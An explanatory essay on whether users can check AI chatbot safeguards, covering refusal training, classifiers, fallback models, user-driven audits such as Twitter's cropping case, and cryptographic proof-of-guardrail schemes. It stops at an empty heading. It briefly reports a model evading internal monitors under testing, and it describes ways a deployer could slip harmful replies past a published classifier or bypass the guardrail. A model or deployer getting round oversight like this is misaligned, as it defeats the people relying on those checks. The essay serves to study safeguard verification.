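# Whether users can verify AI safeguards

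## What AI safeguards are and what checking one would involve

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Companies that offer chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, say they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over inputs and outputs, send some sensitive questions to a weaker model, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Most users reach these products through an app or a website and have no access to the model's internals, the filters or the company's records. Researchers disagree about whether these users can check the companies' claims. Some want users to do the auditing, while others favor cryptographic proof, legal rights or expert auditors with privileged access.

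*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) contains an early version of the user's question. It asks whether a user could verify a company's privacy promises before giving its translation system sensitive documents. The paper defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. It compares the problem with air travel, where passengers trust the manufacturer because of the laws, technologies and institutions around it, not because of its advertising. The comparison leaves open how much of the checking users have to do themselves. The paper also concedes that some important claims cannot be verified.

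### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a user types, "Which cleaning products must I never mix, and why?" This is a sensible household question, but it resembles a dangerous one because some combinations give off toxic gas.

One safeguard is the training that the developer, the company that makes the model, gave it before the user typed anything, which taught it to turn down certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing factual or historical discussion without operational detail. This training therefore doesn't always lead to a refusal. The cleaning question may get a friendly answer that leaves out some detail, and the user cannot see where. The same request can also be answered for one user and refused for another.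 According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the September launch, the model refuses a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Along with the user's message, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. These might set a tone, rule out topics or add safety rules, and they can conflict with what the user wants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's public document on intended model behaviour, explains how its models should resolve such conflicts. Neither users nor outside companies can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, but their instructions can change defaults such as tone. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products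 to intentionally compromise objectivity, but users who cannot read those messages have to trust the company to keep that promise.

Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that examine requests or replies and flag those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that Anthropic built against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the reply a batch of words at a time as the model produces it. It reads the reply together with the prompt, since a passage can look harmless until one knows what question it answers. Running a large classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a lighter one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision.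 An exchange can therefore be passed on and then cleared without any sign to the user. When Anthropic tested the system on live traffic in "shadow" mode, without enforcing its decisions, it flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about one exchange in 2,000.

Classifiers may examine more than the message a user types. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the checks on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models cover every request and everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that a detection in ChatGPT typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply, and that OpenAI may also stop the user from sharing the chat.

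A flagged request can also go to a different, usually less capable model, which is called fallback. For example, Anthropic reruns some flagged cybersecurity requests on the older Opus 4.8 and labels the answer with that model's name. It does not rerun requests flagged as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

OpenAI can still act on the message after the reply has gone out. Automated systems scan users' content and behaviour, and trained staff review what they flag. The staff look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, because some risks show only as a pattern across several conversations. The company may then dismiss the flag, close the account along with the user's other accounts, or notify the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. A single question about cleaning products would be very unlikely to lead to a closed account or a police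 report.

Monitoring now also covers the model's own conduct, since chatbots have begun to carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can halt the task. A ChatGPT user may then be able to review the action before it continues, but if a program is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops without that option.

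### When another company builds the product

Many people use these models through products that other companies build on them, such as a shop's help desk or a homework app. Such a company is called the deployer, and it shares control of the safeguards with the model's developer. The developer controls the training and its own classifiers, and manages the deployer's account. The deployer writes the product's system prompt, can add its own filters, and typically manages its customers' accounts. Each company can monitor only the part of the traffic that it handles.

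Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier block reaches the deployer's software as an ordinary successful response with a machine-readable refusal mark and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Another model takes over only if the deployer has set that up. The deployer's software determines whether the customer sees an explanation, a generic apology or an answer from another model. A refusal written by the model itself has no such mark and, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, arrives as standard text, so even the deployer may have to read the text to recognize the refusal.

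Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), give the example of a workplace chatbot for mental-health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing complaint about stress leads to a therapeutic reply and a formal report on file. Each company in the chain generally sees and controls only its own components. A black-box test, which covers only a system's inputs and outputs, can show that something happened but often not which component caused it, and the employee can see no more than that.

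From the user's side, the safeguards differ a good deal in the traces they leave:

| Safeguard | What the user sees when it acts | What the user sees when it is absent | What would count as confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | A refusal in ordinary prose, or an answer with detail left out | A complete answer | Results from many varied requests, harmful and harmless, on the same model version |
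| System prompt | A change in tone, scope or permitted topics, often with no stated cause | The model's default behaviour | The text of the prompt, with evidence that the service used it in this conversation |
| Classifiers on input and output | A warning, a block or a reply that breaks off | A normal reply | A trustworthy record that the classifier ran on this exchange, and its error rates |
| Fallback | An answer from another model, with a label in some products | An answer from the chosen model, or a plain refusal | Evidence of which model answered and of what triggers a switch |
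| Account enforcement | A warning or the loss of the account | Continued service, for abusers too | An independent review of decisions to ban and decisions not to |
| Later monitoring | Usually nothing; sometimes a paused task or a ban | Nothing | Inspection of the system and its logs by someone with access |

### Observing, challenging, confirming and escalating

Checking a safeguard can mean any of four tasks. The first is observing, which means noticing that a safeguard has acted. For example, a student who asks about toxins for a biology essay observes a fallback when a label shows that a different model answered.

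Challenging a decision means asking someone with the power to change it to look at it again. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs reports losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' résumés. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what the recruiter took to be a form letter. This is only the recruiter's account, and the recruiter is guessing that a classifier made an error. OpenAI says that it may reassess a case in light of new information and will reverse its action if an appeal succeeds.

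Confirming a safeguard is harder because it requires evidence, beyond the company's word, that the safeguard is present and works. For example, a parent can link their account to a teenager's through ChatGPT's parental controls. OpenAI does not let parents read the conversations, but it may notify them in rare cases when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. A parent who has received no notification cannot tell whether there was nothing to detect or the detection failed.

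Escalating means reporting a failure to someone who can act on it. If a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two products that are dangerous together, the customer can complain to the shop. The shop can rewrite the chatbot's system prompt but cannot retrain the model, so the complaint may have to go to the developer, or to a regulator if neither company responds.

In practice, a user may be able to do one of these tasks but not another. The recruiter could easily see the ban and was able to challenge it, but learned nothing from either about how often the same system lets real attackers through.

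### Why missed harm is harder to notice

A safeguard can wrongly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). A user whose harmless request is blocked normally knows it was innocent and has a reason to complain. A false negative looks like normal service, and if the requester wanted the harmful answer, nobody in the conversation has a motive to report it. Anyone who suffers from it later may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

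Never being flagged is weak evidence about whether a classifier is running. At the flag rate Cunningham and colleagues measured, if flags were spread evenly across traffic, a user who sent 100 messages would have about a 95% chance of triggering no flag with the classifier running, and a 100% chance with it switched off. The two chances would be even closer for someone who asks only about recipes and spreadsheets.

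User feedback is probably skewed toward over-blocking. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. People who receive an answer that a filter should have stopped are unlikely to report it as often. Even with over-blocking, users see only individual cases, not the overall rate. Anthropic charges for requests in some categories, including biology, even when its classifiers refuse them before any output. Its stated reason is that its false positive rates are lowest in those categories. A biologist whose question is wrongly refused knows of one false positive but can't test that claim.

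The asymmetry has exceptions. A user may never notice when an overcautious system leaves something out or switches models without telling them. A false negative can also be obvious when the harmful reply goes to someone who didn't ask for it, such as a person in distress or a child.

### Existing, running and working

Companies and their critics often fail to distinguish three claims about a safeguard, each of which needs separate evidence: that it exists, that it ran on a particular response, and that it works.

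A blocked request may show that some safeguard exists, though perhaps not which one, and the same safeguard may not cover the next conversation. For example, Opus 5.5 sends Opus 5 certain biology requests that could serve good or bad ends, but Opus 5 has no biology fallback, so a user who changes models also changes safeguards. Showing that a classifier ran on a particular reply would require a record tied to that reply. One proposed source is remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which program is running. A classifier can also run without protecting anyone, as Anthropic's did in its shadow trial.

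Judging whether a safeguard works requires knowing its error rates over many requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cybersecurity refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a fairly precise claim about effectiveness, but OpenAI chose and scored the tests, and the figure covers only the model's own refusals, not the filters and monitors around it. OpenAI also says it monitors all use of Astra that involves tools. Complete coverage does not guarantee detection, however, and OpenAI reports in the same document that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers pushed it to.

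Published rules are weaker evidence than any of this. OpenAI says its Model Spec is a target that usually runs up to three months ahead of the model's present behaviour, and that it describes the model, not the whole product. A user can cite it to argue that a bad reply is a fault, but can't use it to confirm what the system did.

### What accountability adds

Even if a user confirmed that a safeguard had failed, that alone would not oblige the company to respond. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing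 them distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. Consequences can include fines or bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault and parliament applies the pressure.

By this standard a company's safety page is transparency, which Bovens treats as necessary for accountability but not enough for it. The company decides what to publish, and no particular body has to examine it. An appeal against a ban does have a forum, but it holds the user to account rather than the developer, because the user explains, the company judges, and the user bears the consequences. To hold the developer to account for its safeguards, an outside body has to be able to question it and impose consequences based on its answers. A user's complaint can give such a body evidence, even if the user alone could neither compel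 an explanation nor impose a penalty.

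## The case for users as auditors

Some researchers want users to do more than supply complaints for others to investigate. They argue that people who use a product for their own purposes run into faults that professional testers never think to look for. In a user-driven audit, ordinary users search, alone or together, for harmful patterns in a system's behaviour. Most of the research comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and much of it from one group of collaborators. Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein, who worked together at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote four of the studies below.

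### What expert testers miss

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that experts test only what they think to test, even when they send a system thousands of queries or create fake accounts to see how it treats different kinds of people. Experts may also lack the background to recognise a harm when they see it. Some harms appear only in a particular social setting, or when people use a product in ways nobody planned for.

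In one example, a product team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. After release, they learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches", a kind of bias the team had not looked for.

Shen and colleagues argue that hiring testers online does not solve this problem, because hired testers carry out small tasks that someone else designed and may not resemble the product's users. In a user-driven audit, users decide what to test and can build on each other's results.

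The argument also applies to safeguards that block too much. A developer may never test how its filter handles a beekeeper's question about vaporising oxalic acid, a common treatment for mites, but beekeepers would probably find out soon after release.

### An audit in four stages

Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which users uncovered harmful behaviour during everyday use. They studied four closely and derived a model with four stages: initiation, awareness raising, hypothesising and testing, and remediation. An audit can go through these out of order or stop early.

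Users usually start auditing a system by accident. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. They could tell other users only in their hotel reviews, because the site gave them no other way to communicate. Small businesses that suspected Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising could discuss this more easily, because Yelp had its own forums.

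Next, users guess at a cause and test the guess. The Booking.com guests tried different combinations of marks to see whether the score could fall below 2.5. Shen and colleagues call such guesses "folk theories", and a wrong one can still be useful if it suggests a test. Remediation can mean press coverage, a lawsuit or a change to the product. Users sometimes work around the fault themselves, as TikTok users did when they deliberately watched and commented on videos they believed the app was suppressing.

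Booking.com's users proved their point but got little publicity, and the site later lowered its minimum score to 1, probably as an indirect result. Yelp's critics got a lot of publicity and went to court, where they lost for lack of scientific evidence. These outcomes don't fit Shen and colleagues' suggestion that audits have more effect when users work together, since Booking.com's users worked mostly alone and Yelp's critics were organised.

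A more likely reason is that the two faults needed different kinds of proof. Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that one example can prove from faults that only show up in a comparison. One picture was enough to show that Google Photos had labelled Black people "gorillas". But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney found advertisements suggesting an arrest record beside her own name, she had to search for many names to show that the pattern followed race. AI safeguards can fail in both ways. If a chatbot gives a child instructions for making a weapon, one authentic transcript proves the failure. Showing that its filter blocks Muslims' questions more often than other people's would take many matched questions.

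The 15 cases are weaker evidence for the power of ordinary users than they appear. Sweeney and two others on the list were professional researchers who noticed something as users and then ran formal studies. Shen and colleagues also started from well-known cases and found the rest through news and social media, so they would rarely have come across users whose complaints went unnoticed or were mistaken. They describe their model as "a set of untested assumptions".

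### Twitter's cropping algorithm

The best-known case of users acting as auditors, Twitter's photo cropping, is also the best documented, because the company published its own analysis. From 2018, Twitter used a machine-learning model to crop photos so that previews fitted the screen. The model, trained on data about where people look in pictures, scored each part of a photo by how likely it was to draw attention, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. If a photo showed two people standing far apart, the preview could include only one of them.

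In September 2020, Twitter user Colin Madland posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to detect a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland, who is white. When he swapped the two halves of the picture, the preview still showed him.

Other users began testing the feature. Höppner (2020) reports in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* that the programmer Tony Arcieri uploaded tall collages with the faces of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell in different positions. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the model might be responding to McConnell's red tie, so users swapped the two men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reports that adding more images of Obama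 changed nothing, but using a photo in which his smile had higher contrast reversed the result every time. A Twitter engineer joined the discussion and explained that the system did not use facial recognition.

Vinay Prabhu, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, ran a more controlled test within hours. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*, he posted 92 pictures, each with a different pair of faces. The faces came from a database of standardised portraits. Gizmodo reported that the previews favoured the Black face in 52 of the 92, the opposite of the pattern in the viral examples, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

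*Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (Twitter, 2020) reports that the company tested its image-cropping system for bias before launch. Twitter paired faces from different groups, including white and Black faces, ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, and found no bias. It admitted that it should have published the method at the time.

Three Twitter employees published a second, much larger analysis in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They used photos of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings of groups, they joined two random photos side by side, recorded which person the model selected, and repeated this 10,000 times. An unbiased model would select each group half the time, and with so many trials the margin of error was about one percentage point.

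Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports results that supported some of the users' suspicions. The model favoured white people over Black people by 4 points from an even split, picking the white person about 54% of the time. It favoured white women over Black women by 7 points and white men over Black men by 2 points. Users had also posted examples in which the model seemed to favour men over women, but in the larger test it favoured women by 8 points.

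Some users had complained that the crops centred on women's chests or legs. Twitter checked 100 photos of men and 100 of women and found that about three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an independent audit of tools from Twitter, Google and Apple, disputes that finding. It found high rates of such crops in full-length photos of people in front of backdrops covered in logos.

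Shen and colleagues say that Twitter's early tests missed the racial bias because users were posting pictures in ways the team had not anticipated. The company's account only partly supports this. Twitter had already compared white and Black faces in much the same way as the users did, but its first test was probably too small. A test with 200 trials has a margin of error of about seven points, so it would usually fail to detect a four-point bias. On race, then, the users did more to make the company repeat its test on a large enough scale than to reveal a problem it had not considered.

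Users also came close to a plausible cause. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responds to contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which make lighter skin stand out, while Prabhu's portraits had white backgrounds. Scoring the men's photos separately instead of side by side changed the model's preference from white men to Black men. The user who changed Obama's smile had been testing much the same idea.

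Twitter then largely gave up automatic cropping. In March 2021 it began testing a display that showed standard-shaped photos in full on phones, and it soon released this to everyone, along with an accurate preview for the person posting. Yee and colleagues advised against relying on corrections to the model's percentages instead, because even a perfectly balanced model would take the choice of crop away from the person in the picture. Users had also raised this objection, which measuring bias would not have revealed.

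An earlier complaint about the same algorithm prompted hardly any further tests and no changes from Twitter. In January 2019, a user noticed that Twitter had cropped a news site's picture of two women and two men in a way that cut off only the women's heads. The people who started this audit and the later one had similarly large followings, and Shen and colleagues could not establish why only the later one drew wide participation.

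Cropping was also unusually easy for users to audit. Anyone could test it by posting a picture, the same picture produced the same crop for everybody, and the results appeared publicly on the site where people were discussing them. Chatbots are harder to audit because their conversations are private, their replies vary between attempts, and their filters may leave no visible trace.

### Studies with recruited users

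Viral cases cannot show how well people search for faults that nobody has pointed out to them. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied this with 23 people chosen for their varied backgrounds. Each participant first spent about an hour searching Google Images for harmful results while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days they kept a diary of possible harms in any system they used, and some later met in workshops to discuss their findings.

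The diaries produced 160 reports with supporting evidence, covering gender, race, age, disability, religion, body type and other matters. Participants decided where to look largely from their own experience of prejudice. Group discussion helped them work out what a result meant, which one person often could not do alone. The reports should not all be read as confirmed faults, because the researchers deliberately left the definition of "harm" broad to learn what participants would count as harmful.

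Later projects built tools to make users' findings more systematic. IndieLabel, by Lam and colleagues, lets people without technical training audit a toxicity classifier, a program that scores online comments for abusiveness. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user labels a few examples and the tool estimates how that user would have labelled the rest. The tool does this by collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films based on what people with similar tastes enjoyed. The user can then look for comments where the classifier's scores differ from those estimates.

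Of these projects, IndieLabel comes closest to testing an AI safeguard, since a toxicity classifier does much the same job as a chatbot's safety classifier. It can reveal both abusive comments that the classifier missed and harmless ones that it flagged. However, it needs the classifier's output for a whole collection of comments. A chatbot company would have to provide something similar, because users normally see only their own conversations.

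WeAudit, by Deng and colleagues, helps users audit systems that generate images from text. Users explore and inspect the outputs, reflect on possible harm, write a report, and discuss and verify the findings with others. In a study lasting several weeks, 45 users found subtle failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Park and colleagues write that practitioners who work on AI systems considered the reports specific enough to act on and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the failures were fixed.

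### Sharing the work with AI

In a study published in September 2026, Park and colleagues tested whether AI agents could take on part of the auditing. They asked 71 students on one American university course to look for failures in a shopping assistant. Most of the students had never tried to make an AI system fail. Each worked for 12 minutes without the agents and 12 minutes with them, and about half started with the agents. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures in the shopping assistant's replies, and a third drafted the report. Students could ignore the suggestions, reject the flags and rewrite the draft.

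The average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although 35 of the 71 students found no failure in either round. Individual students also tried a wider range of approaches, but the gain in variety was smaller for the class as a whole. Even without help, the students had collectively tried every type of approach and looked for every type of failure in the researchers' scheme.

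Students did less of the thinking in the assisted round. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word, and some said that after seeing the suggestions they began to write attempts in the same style. When the second agent flagged a failure, students gave it the same category as the agent 96% of the time. But they rejected most of its flags. The agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students' final verdicts counted only 51 as successful attempts. The success rate was based on those verdicts, so part of its increase may come from a change in what students counted as a failure.

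Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shops. Besides a list of failures, they wanted to know what the students had tested without finding a fault, and whether they could replay a successful attempt after a fix to check that it no longer worked. They also wanted evidence that the auditing agents themselves were reliable and up to date. One practitioner said the job was becoming one of managing the agents that do the testing, which leaves less room for the lived experience that was the reason for involving users.

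### When the system adapts to the user

Twitter's users could repeat each other's tests, but two people who type the same words into a chatbot may get different replies because it draws on their past conversations or what it has inferred about them. Safeguards also vary between users. OpenAI, for example, refuses more requests from people it has flagged as high risk. A developer can therefore dismiss a report as a one-off, and other users may be unable to show otherwise.

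In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, an August 2026 position paper that presents no new data, Cha argues that if harm develops over a long exchange with one person, tests by strangers with a blank history will miss it, and the user may be the only one able to see it. Cha criticises three assumptions behind most audits: that testers can specify harms outside real use, that members of a demographic group agree on what is harmful, and that harm stays the same over time. For example, someone might enjoy a chatbot's recommendations of food from their own culture but later find them stereotyped.

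Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation and, if they want, explain why. They could also see how people with similar experiences had described such replies, and adopt or reject those descriptions. The marks would shape how the system treats that user from then on.

If a user's mark changes only their own chatbot, it might well make the product better for that user, but it would do less to check the company's claims, because nobody else learns whether the safeguard fails in general. To find that out, other people need a record they can examine. Park and colleagues recommend keeping the whole sequence of messages with its context, the reason for judging the result a failure, and the versions of the systems involved. A user can save the messages, but often can't tell which version of a filter was running or whether the company had flagged the account.

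Cha limits the argument to harms that people can identify from their own experience, and sets aside material such as slurs, which nearly everyone agrees is harmful. The argument therefore applies better to a chatbot that slowly deepens someone's distress than to one that explains how to make a weapon. Cha mentions suicides linked to chatbots as an example of harm that can emerge from prolonged use and go undetected in one-off tests.

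### Whose experience and whose time

If users search for harms based on their own experience, an audit will cover only the experiences of the people who take part. In DeVos and colleagues' study, no volunteer described themselves as "very conservative", and the researchers ended up with half as many men as women even though they invited every man who volunteered. They suspect that the topic appealed more to people affected by bias. Supporters reply that experts have blind spots too, and that the remedy is to recruit a more varied group and let its members compare findings. That works for harms someone in the group has experienced, but it helps little with risks that hardly any ordinary user has encountered, such as requests for help in making a pathogen more infectious.

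The work also takes time, and companies benefit from it. Cha points out that people whom a system serves badly have the most to correct, and may have to reveal more about themselves to do so, with no guarantee of better treatment. Park and colleagues add that testers may have to read or invent disturbing material.

Paying users is the obvious way to encourage auditing. DeVos and colleagues paid $20 for the interview, $25 for the workshop and $5 for each diary report, up to six reports per participant. That limit covers at most 138 of the 160 reports, so at least 22 were unpaid. In 2021, Twitter offered rewards for finding bias, but Shen and colleagues note that such schemes depend on people with technical skills and that payment can weaken the motives that lead users to investigate. AI assistance reduces the work, but it has the drawback that Park and colleagues observed.

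### From bias to dangerous use

Most of this research concerns bias, but many AI safeguards are meant to stop people from getting help with violence, hacking or weapons. None of Shen and colleagues' 15 cases involves a safeguard that let a dangerous request through. Several involve complaints about false positives, in which users accused a system of wrongly holding material back. These systems include Yelp's review filter, TikTok's recommendations, and the YouTube system that removed advertising from LGBTQ+ videos.

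Supporters can point out that some of the newer work does cover safety. The students in Park and colleagues' study looked for advice that could injure a shopper, such as suggesting supplements in place of medication. Ordinary people can judge much of this advice because they are the ones who would act on it. Help for an attacker is harder for them to assess. Few users could tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and those who could would have good reason not to publish them. A user who tests whether a chatbot will give such help also looks the same to the company's monitors as someone who wants it, and may lose their account. Events where companies invite the public to attack their models remove the risk of losing an account, but only for those who attend.

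Black-box tests often do not show which safeguard failed, even when the failure itself is well documented. When a practitioner in Park and colleagues' study reviewed the students' results, their first question was whether the model itself was at fault or a layer of moderation around it was missing.

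## The case for cryptographic proof that a safeguard ran

Some researchers and companies want chatbots to supply a signed record of the programs that handled a reply, which the user's own phone or computer would check. The user would then have evidence that a filter ran on that reply, without taking the word of the company or of an auditor who inspected the service months earlier.

Project VAIL argues in *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* that it makes little sense to analyse why a model gave an answer before establishing that the answer came from that model. It concludes that whoever runs the model should supply a proof of its identity that users can check, especially where loans or military decisions depend on the output. Statistical tests can also suggest from outside which model a service is running, but with some probability of error. Much the same reasoning applies to filters,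 since a filter's good test results are of little use to someone whose reply never passed through it.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to safeguards. They give two reasons for not leaving the check to auditors. Companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets and won't open them to public inspection, and a bot that works across several platforms has no single auditor that all its users trust.

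### Hashes, signatures and isolated hardware

A hash function turns any file, from one sentence to a large program, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who knows a program's hash can therefore tell whether a copy is exact without comparing the two line by line.

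A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. Only the signer's secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a known company, such as Intel or Amazon.

These two tools cannot show which program a distant computer is running, because its owner could send the hash of one program while running another. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor, is meant to solve this problem. It shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent out servers with TEEs under the name "confidential computing".

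When a program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The TEE can then sign a statement containing that measurement with a key that the program's owner cannot access. In remote attestation, the TEE produces this statement and someone elsewhere checks it.

### Proof-of-guardrail, step by step

Jin and colleagues use "guardrail" to mean a safeguard added around a model. Their scheme, proof-of-guardrail, deals with a deployer who claims to run a public guardrail but skips it, sets it up wrongly or secretly changes it. Suppose the hardware shop from the earlier example says its chatbot passes every reply through an open-source safety classifier, and a customer asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

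The shop first puts the classifier inside a wrapper program, *f*, whose source code is public. All of the chatbot's inputs and outputs, including any requests to outside tools, pass through the wrapper. The TEE loads the wrapper and records its measurement, *m*.

After the measurement, the wrapper loads the shop's own agent, *A*, which includes the system prompt. The agent therefore has no effect on *m*, and the shop can keep it secret.

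The customer's question, *x*, enters the wrapper, which runs the agent under the classifier's supervision and obtains a reply, *r*. The wrapper then hashes the question and the reply together:

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

This value, called a commitment, ties the proof to one exchange. The TEE signs a document containing *m* and *d*, and the wrapper sends the document to the customer with the reply.

The customer's device now makes three checks. It tests the signature with the TEE platform's public key, which rules out a forged document. It compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, which rules out a missing or altered classifier. Finally, it hashes the question it sent together with the reply it received and compares the result with *d*, which prevents the shop from attaching a genuine proof to a different reply. If all three checks succeed, the reply came from the published program.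 The customer can do all of this offline, without ever seeing the shop's agent.

### Tampering, speed and cost

Jin and colleagues built the scheme with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use software tools and post in messaging apps, and used GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran it in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and connected it to Telegram, where people could ask the bot for a proof.

The researchers first tried to cheat the checks by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. This confirms that the researchers implemented them correctly, although a comparison of hashes was unlikely to miss such changes. The trials did not include attacks on the hardware or on flaws in the wrapper, which are harder to rule out.

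They then measured the delay with two guardrails, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 and a fact-checking program called Loki:

| Step | Ordinary server | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check by Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

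Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%. That matches the average of the two rows from the safety test, while all four rows average about 30%. Times also varied a lot between requests, so either figure is rough. Producing the proof added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. These delays wouldn't matter much to a person chatting with a bot.

The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over a 30-day month. This is mainly because the TEE has to hold the guardrail's whole operating environment in memory and so needs a larger machine. The comparison covers only the rented server that ran the agent. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran on other companies' machines for separate fees, so the cost of the whole chatbot would rise by a much smaller factor.

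The proof also has a gap, because Llama Guard did not run inside the TEE. The wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. The proof therefore established that the published program requested a safety check and used the result, but users still had to trust OpenRouter and the host to have run Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. A deployer could close the gap by running the classifier inside a TEE as well, at a higher price.

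### A valid proof with an unsafe reply

A classifier can run, produce a valid proof and still make a mistake. In the same experiment, Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people had labelled as toxic or not. It caught 54% of the unsafe items. The other 46% would get through, and each could carry a valid proof, with a genuine signature, the published program and a hash that matched the text.

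A user sees only what the classifier let through, so the more useful figure may be how much of that was unsafe. In this test it was 13%, but that figure depends on the mix of material. The published figures imply that about 23% of the test items were unsafe. That is probably far more than in a shop's ordinary traffic, where a smaller share of what got through would be unsafe. The classifier also flagged harmless material, which made up 41% of the items it flagged, so a proof that it ran could accompany a wrongful refusal just as easily as a harmful answer.

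A more accurate classifier would improve these numbers, and Jin and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate problem from proving that the classifier ran. But the scheme also requires the classifier to be published, so a dishonest deployer can download it and test replies on it in private until a harmful one gets past. In the paper's example, a bot that gives financial news passes off false advice as checked and attaches a valid proof.

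The private agent is a risk too, because the measurement doesn't cover it. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting deployers add only text, such as a system prompt, and no code.

For these reasons they insist that nobody should interpret or advertise the scheme as "proof of safety". They worry that it could lead people to trust an agent too much. They want users to accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers consider best practice, based on benchmarks and attempts to break them. They accept that most casual users will rely on the community's opinion of a guardrail rather than judge it themselves. Users would still need experts to assess whether the guardrail was any good, even though they would no longer need an auditor to confirm that it ran.

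The scheme also suits small deployers better than large developers, which have reasons to keep their classifiers secret. If Anthropic published the classifiers it uses against weapons misuse, attackers could practise evading them. If it published only their hashes, a user could confirm that the same classifier ran today as yesterday but would not know what it blocks. An outside expert who had tested the secret classifier could vouch for its hash, but then the user would be relying on an auditor after all.

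### Proving a test result, or proving without special hardware

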